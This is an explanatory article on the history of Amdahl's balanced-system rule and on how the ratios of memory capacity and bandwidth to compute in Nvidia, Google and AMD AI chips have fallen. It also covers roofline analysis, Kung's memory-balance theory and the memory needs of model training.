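# Amdahl's balanced-system rule and the falling ratio of memory to compute in AI chips

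## What does Amdahl's rule say, and where did it come from?

Amdahl's balanced-system rule is a rule of thumb for designing balanced computers, in which no part spends long waiting for another. A balanced computer has about one byte of main memory and about one bit per second of input and output for each instruction it executes per second. Engineers usually state the rule in millions, as 1 megabyte (MB) of memory and 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s) of input and output for each million instructions per second (MIPS). The rule is named after Gene Amdahl, who designed the IBM 704 in the 1950s and the architecture of IBM's System/360 family in the 1960s, then left in 1970 to build compatible machines at his own company.

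AI chips are far from these proportions. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion arithmetic operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. If each operation counts as one instruction, a balanced machine of that speed would have nearly a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of memory, thousands of times more than the chip has. How much this gap matters depends partly on the basis for the rule.

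The rule is easily confused with the much better-known Amdahl's law, which concerns parallel computing and has no term for memory. If a fraction S of a job has to run one step after another, and the rest, P = 1 − S, can be spread over N arithmetic units, the speed-up is at most 1 / (S + P/N). With half of the job parallel and 16 units, the speed-up is about 1.9, and it stays below 2 however many units are added. The law goes back to a debate in which Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, defended the single fast processor against the Illiac IV, a proposed machine with 16 arithmetic units under one control unit. Amdahl (2007), in *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law*, described the formula as an upper limit for that one type of machine. He thought it was less of a law than his findings about memory size and I/O, which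 he felt were "lost in the mist of time".

### Capacity, bandwidth and the unit of work

An instruction is one step of a program, such as adding two numbers, comparing them, copying one of them or jumping to another step. Main memory is the storage the processor works from directly. Input and output (I/O) is the traffic between the computer and the devices around it, which in the 1960s were mostly tapes and disks and now include networks.

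Memory has a size and a speed. Memory capacity is the number of bytes it can hold. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between it and the processor. Makers of AI chips quote the speed of the processor itself in FLOP/s. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or a multiplication on numbers in a format akin to scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. Peak compute is the most FLOP/s that a chip can reach. Two ratios follow:

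- capacity ratio = memory capacity ÷ peak compute, in bytes per FLOP/s
- bandwidth ratio = memory bandwidth ÷ peak compute, in bytes per FLOP

The capacity and bandwidth ratios have similar units, and people often shorten both to "bytes per FLOP". A machine with a peak of one trillion FLOP/s, one trillion bytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 100 billion bytes per second has a capacity ratio of 1 and a bandwidth ratio of 0.1. Doubling the memory without speeding it up would double the capacity ratio and leave the bandwidth ratio unchanged. Amdahl's memory rule concerns only the capacity ratio. The other half of the rule concerns the bandwidth of the link to disks, tapes and networks, rather than memory bandwidth.

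Replacing instructions with FLOPs also departs from the original rule. Kuck (1974) pointed out in *Computer System Capacity Fundamentals* that database management, file processing and many other everyday jobs did almost no floating-point arithmetic, so megaflops were irrelevant to them. Amdahl observed in 1970 that about 40% of executed instructions went on housekeeping, such as controlling I/O and calculating addresses. On an AI chip, by contrast, FLOPs can outnumber instructions, because one instruction can trigger a whole block of multiplications. Reading the rule as one byte per FLOP/s is a convention, much more useful for following a trend over time than for judging a single machine.

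### Where the two numbers came from

The textbooks that spread the rule said little about where it came from. In 1991 Lewis Flynn, who worked at Amdahl Corporation after its founder had left, noticed people in a Usenet group quoting versions that sounded wrong to him, so he called Amdahl to ask. He reported the answer to the group in *Amdahl's Rule* (Flynn, 1991).

Amdahl and his colleagues got the I/O figure by measuring what customers ran on the IBM 709 and 7090, the large scientific machines of around 1960. The jobs used about one bit of I/O per instruction, so a machine had to sustain that rate, and its peak I/O had to be a good deal higher to absorb swings in demand. Some of the evidence came from a two-month study at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, which found 1.01 bits per instruction by day and 1.1 to 1.2 by night, though Flynn warned that he might have swapped day and night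 in his notes.

He probably had. In his 2007 memoir, Amdahl gave 1.1 bits for office hours, when users sat at their consoles, and 1.0 for the batch jobs that ran at night. The memoir differs in other ways too. In it, the Livermore test lasted one month, and the laboratory ran it because its staff had heard of the one-bit figure and did not believe it. The original evidence was a set of workload histories from commercial, scientific, engineering and university computing centres, covering IBM's machines from the 704 to the 7094. Both accounts rest on Amdahl's memory of events decades old, and neither includes the underlying data, but they agree on the number and both describe it as an observation.

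Amdahl told Flynn that the cost of memory for the 709 series had influenced the memory figure. On the 7090 he found 2 MB per MIPS more reasonable, and he used that figure in later design work at IBM and at his own company. He said the memory shortage became apparent when IBM's System/370 machines reached 16 MB, the limit of their 24-bit addresses, and faster processors stopped getting more work done. In his memoir, however, Amdahl recalled estimating in 1969 that System/360 would need longer addresses to go beyond about 15 MIPS. Sixteen megabytes for 15 MIPS is close to the familiar 1 MB per MIPS; at 2 MB per MIPS, the limit would have been 8 MIPS. So Amdahl himself seems to have followed the memory half of the rule only to within a factor of two.

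### Case, and the version with bytes

Some authors credit the memory half of the rule to someone named Case. In the 1994 Usenet thread *Amdahl law, 1MIPS need 1MB mem & 1Mb/s I/O*, the computer scientist Mark Smotherman quoted a draft textbook by Gerrit Blaauw and Frederick Brooks, who had both worked on System/360. The draft used "Case's ratio" for the finding that balanced systems have one byte of memory per instruction per second, and "Amdahl's rule of thumb" for the one bit of I/O. It cited Case only as "Case, 19xx".

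He was most likely Richard P. Case of IBM. According to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Case* (2006), Brooks picked him as deputy for the operating system of System/360, and Case later took charge of the architecture of System/370. The identification is based on that link with Brooks. Case and Amdahl worked on the same family of machines, and quite possibly each arrived at the memory ratio.

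Hennessy and Patterson's *Computer Architecture* (fourth edition, 2007), the standard textbook of the field, calls it the "Amdahl/Case Rule". The rule comes first in a list of rules of thumb at the front of the book and specifies about 1 MB of "main memory capacity" and 1 Mbit/s of "I/O bandwidth" per MIPS.

An older oral version of the rule had a higher I/O figure. In *Re: Amdahl's law(s)*, Warnock (1988), a consultant writing from memory and without a reference, gave one byte of main memory and one *byte* per second of I/O for each instruction per second, which is eight times the usual I/O figure. Warnock tied it to the IBM 360 and to COBOL business programs, which were mostly large sorting jobs. The difference may be more than a confusion of bits with bytes. Lynn Wheeler, who had tuned a System/360 Model 67 around 1970, wrote in the 1994 thread that his late-1960s figures for a 1-MIPS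 machine would have been 2 MB of memory and 2 to 4 MB per second of I/O. Sorting moves a lot of data for little computation, and a machine needs spare I/O for its peaks, so a figure for installed I/O would naturally be higher than Amdahl's average.

### Later measurements

As memory became cheaper, mainframes gained memory much faster than they gained I/O. Wheeler compared the Model 67 with the IBM 3081 of about 1980 and found that processor speed had risen about 45-fold and the number of memory pages available to users about 66-fold, while disk operations per second had risen only three- or fourfold. Operators were using memory to hold programs and data that they would once have fetched repeatedly from disk. Dick Wilmot, who had surveyed large mainframes while at Amdahl Corporation in the early 1990s, expected them to settle at about five I/O operations per million instructions. If each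 operation transfers 4 kilobytes, that is 0.16 bits per instruction, about a sixth of the one bit that Amdahl's rule calls for. Wilmot attributed the decline to the falling price of memory.

Amdahl had noticed the same substitution. When virtual memory came in, which loads only the parts of a program in use, I/O per instruction fell, and Amdahl found that the fall roughly matched the share of each program that no longer had to be loaded. Memory and I/O can thus partly replace each other, so a rule that fixes the amount of both partly reflects their relative prices. Warnock thought that about twice the standard amount of memory would let a designer provide somewhat less I/O.

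The best-known re-examination of the rule is *Rules of Thumb in Data Engineering* (Gray and Shenoy, 2000). Gray and Shenoy compared the rule with transaction-processing benchmarks, standard tests that imitate the work of large commercial databases, and concluded that it needed "only slight revision after 35 years". The I/O half held up if the instruction rate was measured on the workload itself. The main revision was to memory, where the ratio was rising from 1 MB per MIPS towards 4. Database designers were adding memory faster than processing speed, the opposite of what later happened with AI chips.

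The condition about measured rates matters because clock speed can overstate how much work a processor does. *Hadoop in Low-Power Processors* (2014) examined a cluster of small Intel Atom processors running Hadoop, a system for spreading large data jobs over many machines, and found that each core completed less than one instruction per clock cycle. The study divided measured I/O by measured instructions to get an "Amdahl number" for each task. One stage of one application had an Amdahl number of exactly one, with network traffic included. Peak FLOP/s, the figure used in an AI chip's capacity ratio, is also an upper limit, so comparing it with Amdahl's measured rates makes the chip look somewhat shorter of memory than it is in use.

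Daniel Siewiorek and Philip Koopman argued for a larger revision in their study of the Titan supercomputer, which Smotherman also quoted in the thread. They argued that the ratios came from an age of batch jobs, run one after another, and that a machine serving many programs at once needed about eight times as much memory and I/O.

### How capacity turned into bandwidth

Some retellings change the quantities being compared. Design & Reuse's *The HPC Bottlenecks of Amdahl's Other Law* (2019), an industry blog post about supercomputers, attributes to Amdahl a 1:1:1 ratio of FLOPs to memory bandwidth to I/O bandwidth. This version replaces instructions with FLOPs, bits of I/O with bytes, and bytes of memory capacity with bytes per second of memory bandwidth. The post then describes the target as "one byte of memory needed per FLOP", which could refer to either capacity or bandwidth. This ambiguity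 probably explains much of the confusion.

Memory bandwidth also matters to balance. *Hadoop in Low-Power Processors* treats it as a further factor to weigh beside the Amdahl number, which seems right. Merging the two ratios is a problem because they can give very different results for the same chip. Someone who hears that an AI chip "breaks Amdahl's rule" may then add storage when the problem is a slow connection, or the reverse.

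*Petascale Computational Systems* (2007) states the memory and I/O laws separately. The memory law is one megabyte of memory per million instructions per second (MIPS), and the I/O law is one bit of I/O per instruction. By these laws, a machine that performs a quadrillion operations per second would need a petabyte of memory and about 100 terabytes per second of I/O. Real designs fell short, and the paper predicted that their processors would spend most of their time waiting for I/O and memory.

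### Moravec's one second

The ratio entered AI forecasting early. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) tried to predict when human-level machines would arrive, and wrote that memory and speed had grown in proportion throughout the history of computing. The first electronic computers had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations per second, medium-sized machines of 1980 had a million of each, and supercomputers of 1990 had a billion of each. Moravec does not mention Amdahl in this passage. He attributes the constant ratio to buyers, who keep asking whether the next dollar would do more good spent on speed or on memory.

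Moravec divided memory by speed to get a "time constant", roughly the time that a computer takes to run once through its memory. At 1 MB per MIPS it is one second, "a nice human interval". The original Macintosh of 1984, with half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, had a time constant of a quarter of a second and seemed fast but cramped. The last model with the same speed had 4 MB, or eight seconds, and felt intolerably slow. (The calculation assumes that the machine gets through one byte per instruction, which is already a small step from capacity towards bandwidth.)

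Moravec then estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS. He took the 1,000 MIPS he thought robot vision programs needed to match the human retina and multiplied by 100,000 for the larger size of the whole brain. For memory, he assumed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which makes 100 million MB. The two estimates give one MB per MIPS, and Moravec took this as a sign that the ratio might hold for nervous systems too. The support is weak because the byte per synapse was a guess, as he admitted, and ten bytes or a different scaling from the retina would have given a different ratio. Based on these estimates, he expected cheap machines to have enough hardware to match the brain in the 2020s.

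He also allowed for exceptions, which have held up better than the constant. The ratio varied with the task. Audio and video processors and the controllers of high-performance aircraft had many MIPS for each megabyte, while time-lapse security cameras had many megabytes for each MIPS.

### A rule without a derivation

Nobody in this history derived either number. Amdahl's rule summarizes what certain customers ran on certain IBM machines, at the prices they paid for memory. Amdahl wrote of the one bit per instruction that neither he nor the people at Livermore "knew why it should have that value". Kung (1985), by contrast, defines a processor as balanced when its I/O time equals its computing time, and derives from that how much memory each type of calculation requires for balance.

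Supercomputer designers have since had a similar argument. For years application scientists warned that memory per processor core was falling with every generation. *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* (2023) lists the demand for more memory per core as one of the field's myths and attributes much of it to old programs, written when memory was plentiful compared with other resources. It recommends that designers start from what an application needs and choose the machine's proportions to match. Flynn drew much the same lesson from his telephone call in 1991, that the first rule of processor design is "Know Thy Workload".

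## How far have AI chips moved away from the rule?

Rubin, the processor that Nvidia began shipping in 2026, has 288 GB of memory and a peak of 4 petaFLOP/s (4 quadrillion FLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, according to Nvidia. Its capacity ratio is about 0.00007 bytes per FLOP/s, about 14,000 times smaller than Amdahl's figure of one. Its memory bandwidth is 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s), so at peak speed it can fetch only one byte for about every 200 FLOPs.

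In 1995, long before AI chips existed, William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" for the point at which processors have become so much faster than memory that they must wait for data. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) retells their argument using the example of a processor that does one operation per clock cycle and finds 80% of its data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. The other 20% has to come from main memory, which means one fetch for every five operations. If a fetch takes more than five cycles, memory limits the speed, and a faster processor gains nothing. Wulf and McKee saw that processors and memory were both improving exponentially, but processors were improving faster, and noted that "the difference between diverging exponentials also grows exponentially".

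Their argument concerned memory bandwidth, but Gholami and colleagues also use the term for a shortage of capacity.

### The ratios chip by chip

The table below covers six of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) for datacenters and four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The figures are the makers' published peaks. Compute is for 16-bit numbers (FP16 or BF16), except for the C870, which had only 32-bit arithmetic. All the compute figures are "dense". Nvidia also publishes higher "sparse" figures for its recent chips, which assume that at least two of every four values are zero and that the chip skips some of the work as a result.

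| Chip | Memory capacity (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Peak compute (trillion FLOP/s) | Capacity ratio (bytes per FLOP/s) | Bandwidth ratio (bytes per FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia C870 (2007) | 1.5 | 0.077 | 0.35 | 0.0043 | 0.22 |
| Nvidia V100 (2018 version) | 32 | 0.9 | 125 | 0.00026 | 0.0072 |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 80 | 2.0 | 312 | 0.00026 | 0.0065 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 80 | 3.35 | 989 | 0.000081 | 0.0034 |
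| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 180 | 8.0 | 2,250 | 0.000080 | 0.0036 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 288 | 19.2 | 4,000 | 0.000072 | 0.0048 |
| Google TPU v4 (2021) | 32 | 1.2 | 275 | 0.00012 | 0.0044 |
| Google TPU v5p (2023) | 95 | 2.8 | 459 | 0.00021 | 0.0060 |
| Google TPU v6e (2024) | 32 | 1.6 | 918 | 0.000035 | 0.0018 |
| Google TPU v7 (2025) | 192 | 7.4 | 2,307 | 0.000083 | 0.0032 |

A few entries have more than one defensible value. The C870's compute figure counts only multiply-adds, while Nvidia's figure of about 0.5 trillion also counts an extra multiplication. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 180 GB of memory for the B200, while some other specifications list 192 GB. Nvidia earlier quoted a bandwidth of 22 TB/s for Rubin, which would raise its bandwidth ratio to 0.0055. None of these choices changes a ratio by more than half.

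The C870, the first GPU that Nvidia sold for datacenters, already had about 230 times less memory than the rule prescribes, so datacenter GPUs have been out of balance in Amdahl's sense from the start. Design choices can also affect the ratio as much as years of progress. Google's v5p has six times the capacity ratio of the v6e, which came out only about a year later. The v6e has roughly 29,000 times less memory than the rule prescribes, the largest gap of any chip in the table.

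The capacities for the recent chips cover only high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips mounted beside the processor. Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and the CPUs can have up to 54 TB of their own memory, compared with 20.7 TB of HBM for the whole rack. Counting both raises the capacity ratio to about 0.00026, the level of the A100's HBM alone. But the GPUs can only reach the CPUs' memory much more slowly, because each pair of GPUs shares a 1.8 TB/s link to it, about a twentieth of the speed of the pair's HBM.

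### The I/O half of the rule

At one bit of I/O per FLOP, a Rubin GPU would need 4 quadrillion bits of I/O per second, or 500 TB/s. Its network connection carries 0.45 TB/s, counting both directions, which is about 1/1,100 of the required rate. NVLink, Nvidia's faster connection between GPUs, carries 3 TB/s, or about 1/170 of the required rate.

Which figure to use depends on what counts as the computer. NVLink joins the 72 GPUs of a rack, so if the rack is the computer, NVLink is internal wiring and only the network counts as I/O. With either figure, Rubin comes closer to meeting the rule for I/O than for memory. By contrast, the old mainframes added memory much faster than I/O.

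### Growth rates since 2007

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough measurement of the trend in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, which covers 102 GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They used theoretical peaks, since no benchmark spans the whole period, and fitted a constant yearly growth rate to each quantity. They then repeated the fit with only the top GPU of each year, chosen by its average peak at 16, 32 and 64 bits. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so they used 32-bit figures in place of 16-bit ones for the earlier years.

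For the top GPUs, 16-bit compute grew 68.7% a year, memory capacity 29.8% and memory bandwidth 29.6%. Dividing the growth factors gives the trend in the two ratios:

- capacity ratio: 1.298 ÷ 1.687 ≈ 0.77
- bandwidth ratio: 1.296 ÷ 1.687 ≈ 0.77

Both ratios therefore fell by about 23% a year, halving every 2.6 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues also fitted compute per unit of bandwidth directly and found that it grew 30.2% a year, which is equivalent to the same decline. Across all 102 GPUs, the decline was slightly faster, about 24% a year.

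Earlier estimates vary more. Gholami and colleagues found that peak compute tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the memory capacity of a single GPU doubled. The ratio of bandwidth to compute therefore fell by about 27% a year, and the ratio of capacity to compute by about 18%. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reported that compute doubled every 2.3 years and both memory measures doubled about every four, so both ratios fell by only 12% a year. However, its compute trend was for 32-bit arithmetic and left out most of the gain from specialized matrix hardware.

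That hardware also makes the 23% figure a poor description of any particular period. At that rate, both ratios would have fallen about 140-fold between the C870 and Rubin, but in the table the capacity ratio fell 60-fold and the bandwidth ratio 46-fold. Much of the drop came when Nvidia introduced 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and Tensor Cores, units that multiply small blocks of numbers at once, in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the two changes raised 16-bit performance by roughly a factor of ten. A jump in the middle of a period steepens the trend line fitted to the whole period, even if growth before and after is slower.

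Memory capacity and bandwidth have grown at similar rates over the long run, but an engineer can trade one for the other in any given product. When Nvidia adopted HBM in 2016, its top bandwidth more than doubled, from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second, while capacity fell from 32 GB on the largest GPU of the previous generation to 16 GB.

AMD's chips, like Nvidia's and Google's, have moved away from the rule. AMD's best GPU of 2025, the MI355X, had 288 GB of memory, compared with 270 GB for Nvidia's B300. It also had 1.12 times the B300's 16-bit compute, so the two chips' ratios of memory capacity to compute were within about 5% of each other.

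### Does the decline continue?

At 16-bit precision, AI chips have nearly stopped moving away from the rule. From the H100 to Rubin, compute rose fourfold, memory capacity 3.6-fold and memory bandwidth 5.7-fold. The ratio of capacity to compute therefore fell by only 11% in four years, while the ratio of bandwidth to compute rose by about 40%. The B300, which came between them, had a capacity ratio of about 0.00012, 1.5 times the H100's. Most of the fall in the bandwidth ratio happened earlier, between the C870 and the V100, when it fell 31-fold. Rubin's bandwidth ratio is only a third below the V100's.

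But 16-bit compute has become a less useful measure, because Nvidia has made most of its recent gains at lower precision. Precision is the number of bits used for each number, and a chip can do more arithmetic in the same area when it uses fewer bits. The H100's lowest precision is 8 bits (the format FP8), at about 2 petaFLOP/s. Rubin's is 4 bits (Nvidia's NVFP4), at 35 petaFLOP/s dense. With each chip at its lowest precision, compute rose almost 18-fold from the H100 to Rubin. The capacity ratio fell from 0.00004 to 0.000008, nearly fivefold, and the bandwidth ratio fell from 0.0017 to 0.00055, about threefold.

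Del Sozzo and colleagues left out 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, reasoning that performance usually doubles when the number of bits halves, so the 16-bit trend can stand for the others. They noted one exception, the B300, whose 4-bit performance is about 3.1 times its 8-bit performance. Rubin is a larger exception. It is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and twice as fast again at 4. That makes it almost nine times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, when the usual doubling would make it four times as fast. The 16-bit trend therefore understates how fast Nvidia's chips have improved for customers who can use the low-precision formats.

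Part of the fall at low precision comes from measuring memory in bytes. A FLOP operates on numbers, and a 4-bit number takes up half as many bytes as an 8-bit one. The H100's memory holds 80 billion 8-bit numbers, and Rubin's holds 576 billion 4-bit numbers (somewhat fewer in practice, since NVFP4 also stores a scale factor for each small block). That is a 7.2-fold increase, compared with 3.6-fold in bytes. Measured in numbers instead of bytes, capacity per FLOP/s falls about 2.5-fold instead of nearly fivefold, and bandwidth per FLOP falls about 1.5-fold instead of threefold.

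Comparing both chips at 8 bits gives the same 2.5 and 1.5, so lower precision does not explain the whole decline. A program that multiplies in 4 bits but keeps some of its data in 8 or 16 also doesn't get the full saving in bytes, so its arithmetic speeds up more than its memory traffic shrinks. The decline has therefore continued since the H100, mainly in capacity, and its size depends on how much of the work customers can move to 4 bits.

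### The world's AI chips taken together

Comparing individual specifications gives every chip model equal weight, regardless of how many are sold. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a total memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, and that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year. It separately estimates that computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Together, these estimates suggest that bandwidth is growing faster than compute, the reverse of the memory wall.

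Both estimates use the same sales data for five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), although the data for the last three begin only in 2024. But the estimates measure different quantities. The 3.3 is a trend in the compute sold each quarter, while the 4.1 appears to describe a running total. A running total that starts at zero in 2022 grows very fast at first, because each new quarter's sales are large compared with the total so far.

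Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about 0.28 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2022 and 16.5 million at the end of September 2025, so compute grew about 4.4-fold a year. Including the incomplete data for the last quarter of 2025 lowers the rate to about 4.0-fold. Epoch AI estimates that memory bandwidth grew 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, a range that allows for uncertainty about which versions of each chip were sold. Within the error of these estimates, the ratio of memory bandwidth to compute across the world's AI chips stayed about constant.

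The fleet comparison also depends on the unit, which seems to be based on 8-bit speed. Epoch AI counts an A100 as 0.32 of an H100, which is the ratio of their 8-bit speeds. At 8 bits the B200 has almost the same bandwidth ratio as the H100, so one would expect a flat total from a fleet made up largely of these two generations. Rubin's 8-bit ratio is about a third lower, but it has yet to affect these totals because Nvidia had recognized no Rubin sales by the end of its quarter in July 2026, according to Epoch.

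Growth in compute has slowed, with Epoch AI estimating that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the fleet's capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as fast as its 8-bit compute. Li's index covers memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s, so it cannot isolate bandwidth, but it gives no sign that the fleet as a whole is becoming less balanced for running agents.

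### Is a FLOP an instruction?

Every ratio so far treats one FLOP as one of Amdahl's instructions, although a single Tensor Core instruction performs many FLOPs. In each clock cycle, a first-generation Tensor Core multiplied two 4-by-4 blocks of numbers and added a third, which takes 64 multiply-adds.

One standard matrix instruction on the A100, m16n8k16, multiplies a 16 × 16 block of numbers by a 16 × 8 block and adds the result to a third block. This takes 16 × 8 × 16 = 2,048 multiply-adds, or 4,096 FLOPs. At its peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, the A100 completes about 76 billion of these instructions per second. It has 80 billion bytes of memory, or 1.05 bytes per instruction per second, which is close to the one byte that Amdahl's rule prescribes.

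The agreement is a coincidence and disappears with the next chip, the H100. Its matrix instruction is larger, multiplying a 64-by-16 block of numbers by a 16-by-256 block, and performs 524,288 FLOPs. The H100 has the same 80 GB of memory and three times the compute, so it has about 42 bytes for each such instruction per second. By this count, Nvidia went from a balanced chip to one with 42 times too much memory, a conclusion that engineers who use the H100 for AI would find absurd.

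Counting instructions therefore makes the ratio depend on how much work the designers put into each instruction. The comparison with Amdahl's machines also fails because the A100's matrix instruction handles far more data than theirs did. An instruction on the IBM 7090 typically fetched one 36-bit word (4.5 bytes) from memory. The A100's instruction multiplies two blocks of 16-bit numbers, totaling 768 bytes, and adds the result to a third block. One byte of memory per instruction was plausible for programs on machines like the 7090, but there is no reason to expect it to suit instructions that handle 170 times as much data.

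Counting FLOPs avoids this problem because a multiplication is the same unit of work on every chip at a given precision. But the figure of 14,000 for Rubin would mean a memory shortage only if each FLOP needed as much stored data as an instruction did in 1960, and in matrix multiplication it needs far less. A single m16n8k16 instruction uses each number from the first block 8 times and each number from the second 16 times.

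## Why can models be trained with so little memory per FLOP?

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, and a chip can use each number in a large matrix hundreds of times after fetching it once. Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOPs a computation performs for each byte it moves from memory. A chip's ridge point is its peak compute divided by its memory bandwidth (the inverse of the bandwidth ratio), which is about 295 FLOPs per byte for the H100. Compute limits a computation's speed when its intensity is above the ridge point. Below that point, memory bandwidth is the limit, and some of the chip's arithmetic hardware sits idle.

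Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, combined the two limits in one formula:

- attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak compute and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit slopes upward to the ridge point and is flat beyond it, like a roof. For example, AMD's Opteron X4 had slightly more than four times the compute of its predecessor, the X2, but the same memory bandwidth because it used the same socket. The ridge point therefore rose from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOPs per byte, and a program that performed one FLOP per byte could run no faster on the new chip.

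### Matrices and vectors

Suppose a chip multiplies two n × n matrices of 16-bit numbers. The product has n² entries, and each takes n multiplications and about n additions, so the total is 2n³ FLOPs. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, which makes 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes. The arithmetic intensity is 2n³ ÷ 6n² = n/3 FLOPs per byte. Larger matrices therefore need fewer bytes per FLOP. The H100 reaches its ridge point when n is about 890.

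Multiplying an n × n matrix by a vector takes 2n² FLOPs, but the chip has to read the whole matrix, which is 2n² bytes, so the intensity is about 1 FLOP per byte at any size. An H100 can do this at no more than 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, about 0.3% of its peak. Generating text for a single user consists mostly of these matrix-vector multiplications.

In training, one matrix holds some of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, also called parameters), and the other holds data for a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words). *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, shows that the intensity at 16 bits is roughly the number of tokens in the batch, as long as the batch is small compared with the weight matrix. About 300 tokens are enough to reach the H100's ridge point, and training batches contain millions.

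Falcon-180B, a language model trained on 4,096 A100s, needed far less memory bandwidth than its GPUs had. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates that each GPU multiplied a 12,288 × 6,144 matrix by a 6,144 × 2,048 one, which takes an A100 about a millisecond at full speed. The two matrices and their product take up 227 MB at 16 bits, and the A100 can move that much data in 0.11 milliseconds. After this forward pass, training needs two more multiplications of the same size to work out how to change the weights, and these have the same ratio of computation to data moved.

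Lower precision does not necessarily reduce the required matrix width. Going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the H100's arithmetic speed and halves the bytes per number, so the matrices still have to be about 890 wide. On Rubin, the required width rises from about 625 at 16 bits to about 1,370 at 4 bits, because the speed grows by a larger factor than the bytes per number shrink.

### Kung's theory of balance

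The n/3 formula assumes the chip fetches each number only once. Large matrices don't fit in on-chip memory, so the chip works through them in blocks and fetches the same numbers repeatedly. With more on-chip memory, the chip can use larger blocks and fetch each number fewer times.

Kung (1985), in *Memory Requirements for Balanced Computer Architectures*, worked out how much memory a processor needs to stay balanced. His processor has a computing speed, a rate at which it exchanges numbers with the outside world (its I/O rate), and a local memory of M numbers. If a balanced processor's computing speed grows α times relative to its I/O rate, it will wait for data unless it can do α times as much work with each number it brings in. For many computations, a larger local memory makes that possible.

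A processor with local memory for M numbers can multiply two N × N matrices by computing one √M × √M block of the product at a time. Each block takes N × M multiplications but only 2N√M incoming numbers, so the work per incoming number grows with √M. Increasing that ratio by a factor of α therefore requires α² times as much memory. The table gives Kung's results, with an example in which compute doubles relative to I/O and the local memory starts at one million numbers.

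| Computation | Local memory needed | Example with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | α² × M | 4 million |
| Repeated updates of a three-dimensional grid | α³ × M | 8 million |
| Fast Fourier transform, sorting | M to the power α | 1 trillion |
| Matrix times vector | No amount is enough | None |

The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, needs so much memory because the work per number moved grows only with the logarithm of the memory size M. Doubling that work therefore requires squaring M. In matrix-vector multiplication, the processor uses each matrix entry only once, so storing it for later doesn't help, and only more bandwidth does.

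Kung cited Amdahl's rule for the general idea that faster processors need larger memories, but his theory gives quite different advice. If compute and I/O both grow tenfold, α is 1 and the processor needs no extra memory to stay balanced, whereas Amdahl's rule would call for ten times as much. The amount depends on the type of computation and on the ratio of compute to I/O. (Kung assumed that the problem was much larger than the local memory, so his theory doesn't cover the space needed to store the problem itself.)

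For matrix multiplication, the H100 has more than enough memory by this standard. Computing the product in square blocks b numbers wide gives an intensity of b/2 FLOPs per byte at 16 bits, so the chip reaches its ridge point when the blocks are about 590 wide. A block that size takes up 1.4 MB if each running total is stored in 32 bits. The H100 has about 120 MB of on-chip memory of all kinds, according to the specifications that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used.

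The same calculation works one level up, with the 80 GB of HBM as the local memory and the network as the I/O. A block 200,000 numbers wide would fill the HBM and allow 100,000 FLOPs for each byte that arrived, so 10 GB/s of network traffic could keep the chip busy, a fifth of the 50 GB/s that a standard 400-gigabit link carries. Real models have much smaller matrices, so they cannot get this much reuse, even with more HBM.

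### What a training run has to store

The chips also have to hold the model. A common training setup uses 2 bytes for each weight and 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change the weight). It also keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients, at 4 bytes each, for a total of 16 bytes per parameter. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* describes a setup with no second copy of the weight and doesn't count the gradient, so its total is 10 bytes.

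At 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 8 petabytes, 500 times what the model needs. Under Amdahl's rule, the cluster would need about 100 exabytes, or 12,000 times what it has.

The chips can use this pooled memory only if they divide the model among themselves. In the simplest form of data parallelism, each chip stores a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. An 80 GB chip could then train a model with at most 5 billion parameters, at 16 bytes each. In fully sharded data parallelism, each chip instead stores a slice of the weights and running averages, and the chips send one another each layer's weights shortly before they need them.

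Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, because they are used to compute the gradients. Activations often take up more memory than the model. Developers can save memory by discarding most of them and recomputing them later. The forward pass is a third of the work of a training step, so repeating all of it adds a third to the FLOPs. According to How To Scale Your Model, memory capacity typically does not limit the first and largest stage of training when developers use this technique and a very large number of chips.

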